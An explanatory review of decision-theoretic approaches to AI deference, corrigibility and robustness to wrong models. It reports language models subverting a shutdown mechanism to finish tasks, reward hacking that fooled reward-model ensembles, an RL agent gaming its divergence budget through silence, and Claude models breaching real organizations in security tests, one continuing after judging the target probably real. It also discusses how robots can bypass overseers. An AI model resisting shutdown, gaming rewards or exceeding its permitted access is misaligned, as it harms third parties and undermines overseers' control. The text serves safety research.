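If the robot always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the request. The human refuses on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it averages 2, so the overall average is 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the human can infer from a request that the code is modern. The human then refuses only on version 1.0, and the overall average rises to 1.75.

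Telling the human more never lowers the best result the pair can achieve, but reaching that result may require the robot to defer less. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always asks when the human sees only the first digit. When the human sees the full number, the best arrangement has the robot run one of two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33.

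If the robot can report everything it has observed, some optimal arrangement has it always defer. Partial improvements in communication may not help. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which adding one possible message moves the robot from always deferring to almost never deferring. They also consider people who infer nothing from the fact that the robot asked. Giving such people more information can make the outcome worse, so a robot could have a reason to keep them less informed.

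Their robots have correct models, but the results show where a wrong model would do damage. A robot that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer. A robot that mistakenly believes it does, perhaps because its model leaves out something the person can see, would also conclude that asking is pointless.

### Does hedging help?

A robot that doubts its models could guard against the worst of them, and whether it then defers depends on which models it doubts. In the original example, the action is worth 2 with probability 0.8 and −3 otherwise. Suppose the human usually errs 10 percent of the time. The next table gives the worst-case value of acting and of waiting, depending on which quantities the robot allows to vary. Switching itself off is always worth 0.

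| What the robot guards against | Worst case for acting | Worst case for waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.38 | Waits |
| Human error up to 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.94 | Acts |
| A chance of a good outcome as low as 0.6 | 0 | 0.96 | Waits |
| Both of these | 0 | 0.48 | Waits |
| Both, with the limits at 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Switches itself off |

In the second row, a robot that would have waited bypasses the human once it becomes cautious, because it guards against bad overseers but takes its own estimate of the action for granted. If it is also slightly pessimistic about that estimate, it waits. With human error up to 0.3, the robot defers once it allows that the chance of a good outcome could be just under 0.78 instead of 0.8.

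A designer who wants deference should therefore make the robot doubt its own judgment at least as much as it doubts the overseer's. Cohen and Hutter's agent already has this bias toward its mentor. The bias makes the robot do worse when the overseer is unreliable. In the fourth row, if the original estimate of 0.8 was right and the human errs 30 percent of the time, the robot loses 0.06 by waiting.

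The multiplier rule can restore deference without anyone choosing ranges. The earlier robot, which is 99 percent sure of the action and has an overseer who errs 5 percent of the time, acts when λ is zero, waits for the overseer once λ passes about 0.48, and prefers to switch itself off above about 2.5. It waits because the rule mostly raises the probability it assigns to the worst outcome, −3, and that outcome is twenty times less likely if the overseer has to approve the action first. As with the novel action, no λ helps if the robot assigns the bad outcome zero probability. And if the worst outcome came from stopping, as it might halfway through an operation, the rule would push the robot to ignore the overseer.

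Neth adds a warning about this whole approach. The theorem that free information is never harmful assumes expected utility. Agents that give extra weight to bad cases sometimes prefer not to learn, because they also give extra weight to the chance that the evidence will mislead them. In the earlier urn example, betting on black was a good plan, but an agent that expected to update each distribution separately could foresee that it would abandon that plan, so it would rather commit to black without hearing anything. Infra-Bayesian updating removes that particular reason to avoid information.

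Neth also doubts that any real agent will meet the theorem's other condition, certainty that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent would know that its own reasoning could fail. If it gives such a failure any probability, it should refuse free information in some situations. This rules out a universal guarantee for such agents, but it doesn't show that refusals would be common. Neth replies that one refusal could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that misleading signals, at least, are widespread.

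### Shutdown that does not depend on doubt

If deference based on uncertainty fails when the uncertainty is wrong, a designer can try to make shutdown work regardless of what the robot believes. Carey proposes a shutdown module small and simple enough for people to verify rigorously. It would watch for shutdown commands and override the robot's other decisions. The rest of the system would need a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, even if the reward function, prior or list of actions contained serious errors.

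Carey considers this feasible but doesn't build it. The override is the easier part, and it isn't enough. In his table, the faulty robot obeyed the button when a press reached it but avoided the button when it could. Verifying a few hundred lines of code wouldn't establish what incentives the rest of the much larger system has.

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to supply those incentives. ("Corrigible" means willing to accept correction and shutdown.) His agent has five separate utility functions, which he calls heads, in order of priority:

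1. Deference, which pays 1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch usable.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects, measured by how much an action changes what could be achieved on a range of other goals.
5. The ordinary task.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on the safety heads. Suppose deference has a weight of 16 and the task a weight of 1. The overconfident robot described earlier saw an advantage of 0.07 in acting without approval. It would now lose 32 on the deference head by doing so, so it waits. Carey's sign error would not change this if it affected only the task utility, because Nayebi's one-step theorem holds for any task utility within fixed bounds.

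The design moves the specification problem into the safety heads, where a sign error on deference would be disastrous. Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure is at most a constant times the errors in the learned utilities and in planning. The guarantee requires the utilities to be accurate for every possible history. Suppose the five weights are 16, 10, 8, 7 and 1, task payoffs range from −3 to 3, and any irreversible action incurs the full penalty. Even with perfect planning, a 1 percent bound on failure would then require the total utility to be within about 0.0015 of its true value in every history.

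The extension to many steps requires the safety margin at each step to exceed anything the agent could gain later. Given how the weights are ordered, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9, so that a payoff one step away counts for less than about 11 percent of an immediate one. An agent that plans a week of work would need a far higher discount factor.

The design also relies heavily on human oversight. In the one-step game, the agent seeks approval for everything, and Nayebi's proof that the agent benefits people assumes an overseer who shuts it down whenever the expected result is worse than stopping. Without such an overseer, an agent can satisfy every safety condition and still do harm. If someone modifies the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the new version will ever misbehave, although checks over a limited number of steps are still possible. Nayebi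 says his results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

Nayebi's weights are finite, while Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown instruction infinite priority over the task. They start from Elliott Thornley's result that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer its shutdown button pressed or unpressed, and will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. Their solution makes the preference depend on the human's instruction. The agent prefers to stay on if the human says to continue, but if the human says to shut down, evading shutdown is never permissible, however valuable the task is.

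They acknowledge that this dependence is simple to state but hard to learn from preference data. Giving shutdown infinite priority over the task also has odd consequences under uncertainty. The agent would sacrifice any amount of useful work to lower its chance of missing a shutdown command by one in a billion. It would also have to obey a false command just as strictly, which makes it more important to settle who may give the order.

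Some form of priority does seem necessary for language models, because instructions alone have been unreliable. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers normally intend the system prompt to take precedence.

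Another design leaves gaps in the agent's preferences by having it compare two courses of events only if they last equally long. The agent prefers doing more work before a given shutdown time but has no preference between shutting down now and shutting down later. This removes the motive for resisting shutdown, but the agent may still resist, because an agent with no preference between two options may take either. The designer has to add a rule for those choices, and whether the agent resists shutdown then depends on that rule.

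### Several agents with one overseer

An agent that would defer on its own can also stop deferring when another agent is present. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same manager. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The randomness of the manager's decisions, k, is also 1. If the other agent is off, waiting is worth 0.49 and launching at once is worth 0.48, so each agent waits.

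When both agents are active, an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. If the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting. The second agent reasons the same way, and the only stable pair of fixed choices is for both to launch without asking.

These two agents hold contradictory beliefs about the same campaigns, so at least one is wrong. But agents that agree can fail as well. Suppose both expect a gain of 0.4 from each action, which is below the 0.5 limit for deference, and running the two actions together adds another 0.15. If one agent acts, the other expects to add 0.55 by acting, which is above the limit, so it acts too. Both acting without approval is then a stable outcome.

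Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. The other agent's choice then adds the same amount to every option, so an agent that would wait if it were alone also waits when the other agent is present. They suggest designing systems to approximate this condition, for example by giving agents tasks that don't interact. In their model, both agents choose at the same time without communicating, and they leave open whether communication would help. A deference head like Nayebi's might avoid the problem because it rewards an agent for waiting whatever the others do, but his theorems cover only a single agent and the sub-agents that inherit its values.

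## When the set of feared errors is itself wrong

In the last section, hedging kept a robot deferential only when it was uncertain about the right quantities. Every hedge has this limitation. An agent guards against the models in its robustness set, and if the true model lies outside that set, what actually happens may be much worse than the worst case it prepared for.

### What each guarantee takes for granted

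The limit on risk in Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem rises as the true world model's prior weight shrinks. If the true model isn't on the agent's list, its weight is zero and the theorem gives no limit. The model that warns of the catastrophe would probably be missing too, because it is a copy of the true model up to the moment the catastrophe happens. Cohen and Hutter consider it harmless to assume that the true model is on their full agent's list, but nobody can build that agent, and a practical one would need a much shorter list.

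The harm guardrail from Bengio and colleagues needs a true theory with a positive prior weight. Without one, they note, belief concentrates on the closest wrong theories if the observations are independent, as it did for the coin agent. Suppose the cautious guardrail supervises that agent, counts a lost bet as harm, and starts with equal weights on the 0.9 and 0.4 models. A bet on tails loses when the coin lands heads, so the guardrail first estimates the risk at 90 percent. With α at 0.01, it drops the 0.9 model after about 20 typical tosses, and its estimate falls to 40 percent, below the true risk of 60 percent. Lowering α to one in a million only postpones this mistake to about the 60th toss.

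Lanzani designed his agent for the case in which all its structured models are wrong, but he still assumes that the truth lies in a wider set of unstructured alternatives. The agent measures how badly its models fit by comparing them with this set. For a coin, the set can include every possible chance of heads. Then, if the agent's only structured model is 0.4, the true chance is 0.6 and c is 0.1, λ settles at about 0.81 and the agent declines to bet. But if the designer allows only alternatives between 0.35 and 0.45, the best of these fits the data only slightly better than 0.4 does, so λ settles near 0.36 and the agent goes back to its losing bet on tails.

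### Events the reference model calls impossible

Robust control penalizes distributions instead of listing feared errors, but its reference model still limits what the agent can fear. The penalty is relative entropy divided by λ, which is infinite for any distribution that allows an outcome the reference model rules out. As with the novel action earlier, no λ, however large, makes the agent fear that outcome.

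Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues make this part of their definition of a divergence, so the Gini index has the same problem. Lanzani rules the problem out by assuming that, for every outcome that can really happen, the ratio of each structured model's probability to the true probability stays above some positive minimum. A designer who doesn't know what can happen can't check this assumption.

One repair is to mix a small probability of every listed outcome into the reference model. Suppose that in the reference model a novel action always gives a reward of 1, and the designer adds a probability ε that it gives 0. If the alternative is a familiar action that always gives 0.6, the agent refuses the novel action once λ exceeds roughly ln(1/ε)/0.6.

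| Added chance of failure, ε | λ at which the agent refuses |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| One in a billion | 34.5 |
| One in a million | 23.0 |
| One in a thousand | 11.5 |

Raising an outcome's probability from zero to one in a billion changes what the agent can fear, but no realistic amount of data could distinguish the two values, so the designer has to choose ε without evidence. The repair also covers only outcomes on the list, so it does nothing about a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

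Another repair is to change the distance. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also define a broader class of statistical distances that can put a finite penalty on "impossible" outcomes. One example is total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. But total variation can make the agent fear too much. Suppose the outcomes include a disaster worth −1,000, which the reference model rules out for both actions. Once λ passes about 0.001, the worst case for each action moves all the probability to the disaster. Both actions then have the same value, and the agent has no reason to prefer either one. Relative entropy avoids this problem by making the agent trust the reference model completely about what is impossible.

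### Ensembles that share their errors

Researchers who can't compute with every plausible model often train a few models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. An ensemble is a practical substitute for a robustness set, but it works only if its members make different mistakes.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on reward models, which learn from human judgments to score a language model's answers. A language model trained to earn high scores can exploit errors in the scoring, which is called reward hacking. For each task and model size, the researchers pretrained five models and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. The runs differed only in their random seeds, which also determined the sample of pretraining text.

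All 25 models were about equally accurate on examples like those they had trained on, but they disagreed about less familiar text. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time in two of the three tasks. Combining models therefore helped. One test on summaries used a larger reward model, trained on the same human judgments, to compare outputs. The output chosen by a single reward model beat the language model's original output 85.3 percent of the time. The figure rose to 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run and to 90 percent for an ensemble whose members came from five.

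Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for reward hacks that the more diverse ensembles had failed to stop. They found five.

| Task | What happened as training went on | Comparison with the human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | About half the answers became lists | About 8 percent were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike |
| Summaries of online posts | Summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original | People preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying |
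| Factual news summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers | Not applicable, since these models learned from labels of factual consistency |

Every model in each ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so no way of combining the scores could have exposed the problem. If five models score a bad answer between 2.0 and 2.2, even taking the lowest score gives it 2.0. That method is the closest equivalent to maxmin, and it generally did worse than the other methods the researchers tried.

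Adding members to an ensemble doesn't fix an error they all share. Suppose each of five models has a 10 percent chance of missing a flaw. If the misses are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if a common bias makes them all miss the flaw in 5 percent of cases, the ensemble will fail at least 5 percent of the time, however many members it has. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the line between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Training the language model pushes its output away from that data.

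The reward models in these ensembles had at most 3 billion parameters, so the particular hacks are now mainly of historical interest. Later researchers have tried to make ensembles more varied and reduce the compute they need. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model that combines specialized components, reviews ensembles whose members share one backbone and differ only in their final layers, along with work that stresses diverse reward signals. These two aims conflict if shared pretraining causes members to make the same errors, as the 2023 results suggest, because a shared backbone saves compute by giving every member the same pretraining. The review doesn't test whether members of newer ensembles still make the same mistakes as one another.

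### Staying close to an imitation

A designer who distrusts an agent's model of reward can keep the agent close to a policy people trust. Taylor's quantilizer did this by sampling from trusted actions. Developers of language models commonly do something similar in training, using relative entropy to penalize the model for moving away from a base policy that has learned to predict human text. But the base policy only imitates the people it learned from, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to an imitation and still behave very differently from the people being imitated.

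Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but the imitation of that person has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. If an agent is certain to take the action, its relative entropy from the imitation is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, but its relative entropy from the person is infinite. A designer who limits relative entropy from the imitation to 7 nats would therefore allow the action.

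Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be large enough to matter even for an ideal Bayesian imitation. Their proof reuses the idea behind the precedent theorem. For every hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until an unprecedented event E, and then predicts behavior that earns nearly the maximum reward. Data from before E can't distinguish the two, so if the second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight. After E, the agent can follow the reward-seeking behavior for as long as it runs while diverging from the imitation by at most Δ bits in total. If Δ is 20, that limit is about 14 nats.

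In the precedent theorem, hypotheses like this restrained the agent because it prepared for the worst of them, but here the agent exploits them. Simple events and simple goals make Δ small, and maximizing reward is a simple goal. More training data affects the bound only by using up some of the simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

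They also trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The agent earned reward when another program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. The same base model, Mixtral, played the student and served as the base policy. The researchers gave the agent a budget of 10 or 20 nats for each episode of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more nats. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7 percent of the time.

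An agent that always behaves in a way that has a probability of 1 in 22,000 uses about 10 nats of its budget. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably further from human behavior than its budget suggested. The experiment is small, and they acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence was also simple for reasons other than maximizing reward. But the experiment does show an agent using up a modest budget early to reach a simple, unhelpful pattern, which it can then continue with almost no further budget.

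Total variation would be a worse constraint. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total-variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected reward, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. Relative entropy at least puts an infinite penalty on any action the base policy rules out, so the agent can't cause a disaster that requires such an action. In robust control, the same kind of penalty has the drawback of stopping the agent from fearing some disasters.

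Their remedy is to make the imitation pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted person, where the plausible models are chosen with the same α rule as the cautious guardrail. Suppose one model gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The pessimistic imitation uses 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the person's true policy is among the plausible models, the imitation never makes an action more likely than the person would, so an agent that stays within a budget of the imitation also stays within that budget of the person.

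This again depends on the set containing the truth, and nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation. An ensemble might work, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Cohen's later work with Ebtekar, the Golden Handcuffs agent, relies instead on mentors who take control themselves. This avoids trusting an imitation, but it requires people to be available.

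### Taking real systems for simulated ones

An agent can have a good model of two situations and be wrong about which one it is in. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations during cybersecurity tests meant to take place in a simulated network. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar breach.

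The models mostly mistook real systems for simulated ones. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic as saying that in most cases they held "a false belief about whether the environment was real". Anthropic also reported no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. An internal research model stopped once it recognized that it had reached a real system.

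Claude Opus 4.7 did not always stop, and Help Net Security reports that its incident was the only one in which a model continued after concluding that the environment was probably real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that in two of four runs, the model noted that the target seemed genuine but reasoned that the target must still be part of the exercise.

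These accounts come from the company, and a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behavior. The models also weren't running any of the decision rules described here. Still, the incidents show how a hedge could fail. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that a target is simulated, gains 1 by completing the exercise, and counts breaking into a real system as a loss of 1,000. Continuing is worth about −9, so even an ordinary expected-utility agent would stop. It would continue only if it put the chance that the target was real below about one in a thousand. An agent might do that if it took its instructions as certain.

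But in those two runs, the agent needed to doubt whether it had permission as well as whether the target was real. It reasoned that the target might be real but that someone had deliberately included it in the test. A designer who had listed only "simulated" and "real" as hypotheses would have left out the one that mattered, "real, and wrongly assumed to be part of the test".

### The regress

A designer can respond to each of these failures by enlarging the set, adding the missing theory, a few more reward models or another hypothesis about the test. But the larger set may also omit the truth, which is a reason to enlarge it again. Each enlargement can lower an action's worst-case value but never raise it. If the set grows to contain every distribution over outcomes, the agent values each action by the worst outcome that could conceivably follow it, and is as timid as the most pessimistic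 agents described earlier.

The designer has to stop adding models to the set at some point, and a worst-case rule can't determine when. A designer who stops because the remaining models seem too implausible is judging their probability, which the set was supposed to make unnecessary.

Lanzani's measure of fit has a version of this problem. When outcomes can take any value on a scale, such as temperatures, an unrestricted set of alternatives includes one that puts all its probability on exactly the temperatures the agent has seen. This alternative fits infinitely better than any smooth distribution, including the true one. The agent would conclude that its models fit infinitely badly, even if one of them were correct. Lanzani therefore excludes such alternatives, but a designer who excludes too many alternatives will build an agent like the coin agent whose alternatives stopped at 0.45.

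### Testing the fit

An agent doesn't have to fear every missing model equally if it can detect that something is missing. It can do this by testing how well its existing models fit what it observes, even if it can't identify the missing one. In the security tests, the instructions implied that any attempt to reach the internet would fail. A successful connection was therefore evidence that the instructions were wrong, and an agent that then checked its situation could have stopped before harming an outside organization.

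Lanzani's rule might react too weakly, however, because it averages misfit over the whole record. Suppose one of an agent's 1,000 observations was an outcome to which its model gave a one-in-a-million chance each time. The best alternative model gives that outcome a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the log-likelihood ratio is about 5.9 nats. With c at 0.1, λ rises only to about 0.06. A statistician would be suspicious, because under the agent's model the chance of seeing even one such outcome in 1,000 observations was only 0.1 percent. The rule is better suited to persistent errors, such as a wrong estimate of a coin's bias, than to a single informative surprise.

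If a model gives an outcome zero probability, the model's likelihood falls to zero as soon as that outcome happens. If every structured model gave it zero probability, the misfit becomes infinite, and the agent goes from no fear of that outcome to unlimited fear. This is the right reaction to a harmless surprise, but it comes too late if the outcome was the disaster itself.

Tests can also look for unfamiliar inputs instead of wrong predictions. When half the answers became lists, no model in the ensembles penalized the change, but comparing those answers with the human preference data, where only 8 percent were lists, would have revealed it. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend measures of uncertainty that account for distance from the training data. Such a measure flags unfamiliar inputs even when all the models agree, but it also flags harmless ones, so someone still has to decide which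 alarms deserve attention.

### Catch-all hypotheses

An agent can also stop the regress by adding a single hypothesis that stands for everything it hasn't thought of. It gives this catch-all a weight and estimates how well each action would turn out if the catch-all were true. An expected-utility agent can then take unknown possibilities into account without preparing for the worst of them.

Critics object that the agent's caution depends on the weight of the catch-all and on how much worse the novel action would be under it. Nobody has a good basis for either number, they argue, because by definition nobody has described the possibilities the catch-all covers. In the earlier choice between a familiar action worth 0.6 and a novel one worth 0.96, suppose the catch-all has a weight of 5 percent. If the unknown possibilities are equally bad for both actions, the catch-all doesn't affect the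 choice. The agent refuses the novel action only if they make it worse than the familiar one by more than about 6.8. If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, that gap can be at most 1, and the catch-all would need a weight of about 26 percent to change the decision.

The catch-all's weight also has to change with experience, so the catch-all must make predictions. For the coin, it could give heads and tails equal probability. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, this fits better than either of the agent's models, and belief gradually moves to the catch-all. An expected-utility agent would still bet on tails, because the remaining weight on the 0.4 model gives tails a tiny apparent advantage. But an agent that also hedges, even mildly, with any fixed λ above zero would eventually stop making this losing bet.

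The catch-all works less well when there are more possible outcomes. Suppose each observation has 1,000 possible results, and the catch-all gives each a probability of 0.001. A wrong but specific model might give the actual results a probability of 0.01. After six observations, the odds against the catch-all have grown by a factor of a million. Bayes' rule favors the hypothesis that gave the observed results a higher probability, and the catch-all gives each result a low probability because it has to cover all of them.

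Some decision theorists would estimate the catch-all's weight and value from similar past decisions. If 30 of 1,000 earlier software updates caused unforeseen problems, with an average loss of 2, the designer could subtract 0.06 from the value of the next update. This is reasonable for updates, but the first use of a new kind of AI system may have no comparable record, and the designer may have reasons to expect both unforeseen harms and unforeseen benefits. A range of weights would be more honest than a single weight, but an agent that guards against the worst weight in the range faces the regress again.

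The objection that the catch-all is arbitrary is strong, but it also applies to leaving the catch-all out, which gives unknown possibilities a weight of zero and is usually a worse choice. A designer can still use the catch-all to find out which decisions depend on it. The arbitrariness does no harm if one action is best for every defensible weight and value, but if a small change to either reverses the choice, the agent has a reason to ask for help.

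### Safeguards outside the agent

A designer can also limit the damage an agent could do, regardless of what it believes. A sandbox that really has no connection to the internet protects outside companies from an agent that thinks those companies are simulated. Carey's verified shutdown module is appealing for the same reason. But a safeguard outside the agent can still fail. The guardrail from Bengio and colleagues can check an agent of any design, but it relies on its own theories, and a missing theory can cause errors in the guardrail as easily as in a planner.

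Layers of protection help most when they fail independently. If an agent's caution and its containment each fail once in 100 dangerous situations, and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in 10,000. In the 2026 incidents, one mistake undermined both. Kumari reports that the company attributed the internet access to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. The people responsible believed that the machines were isolated and said so in the models' instructions, which gave the models a reason not to worry about containment.

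Other safeguards were deliberately left out. Anthropic states that the models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring it uses against misuse in its public products. It began reviewing transcripts on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified the three incidents by July 24. Financial Express reports that the earliest incident happened in April, so the review limited further harm but came months too late to prevent the first breach.

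A more independent safeguard would check the facts directly instead of relying on the designers' beliefs. For example, before each test, a simple program could try to reach the internet from the test machine and cancel the run if it succeeded. The program would need no model of the agent or list of the ways the agent might be wrong. But someone would have to think of checking the connection, and other safeguards depend on similar foresight.
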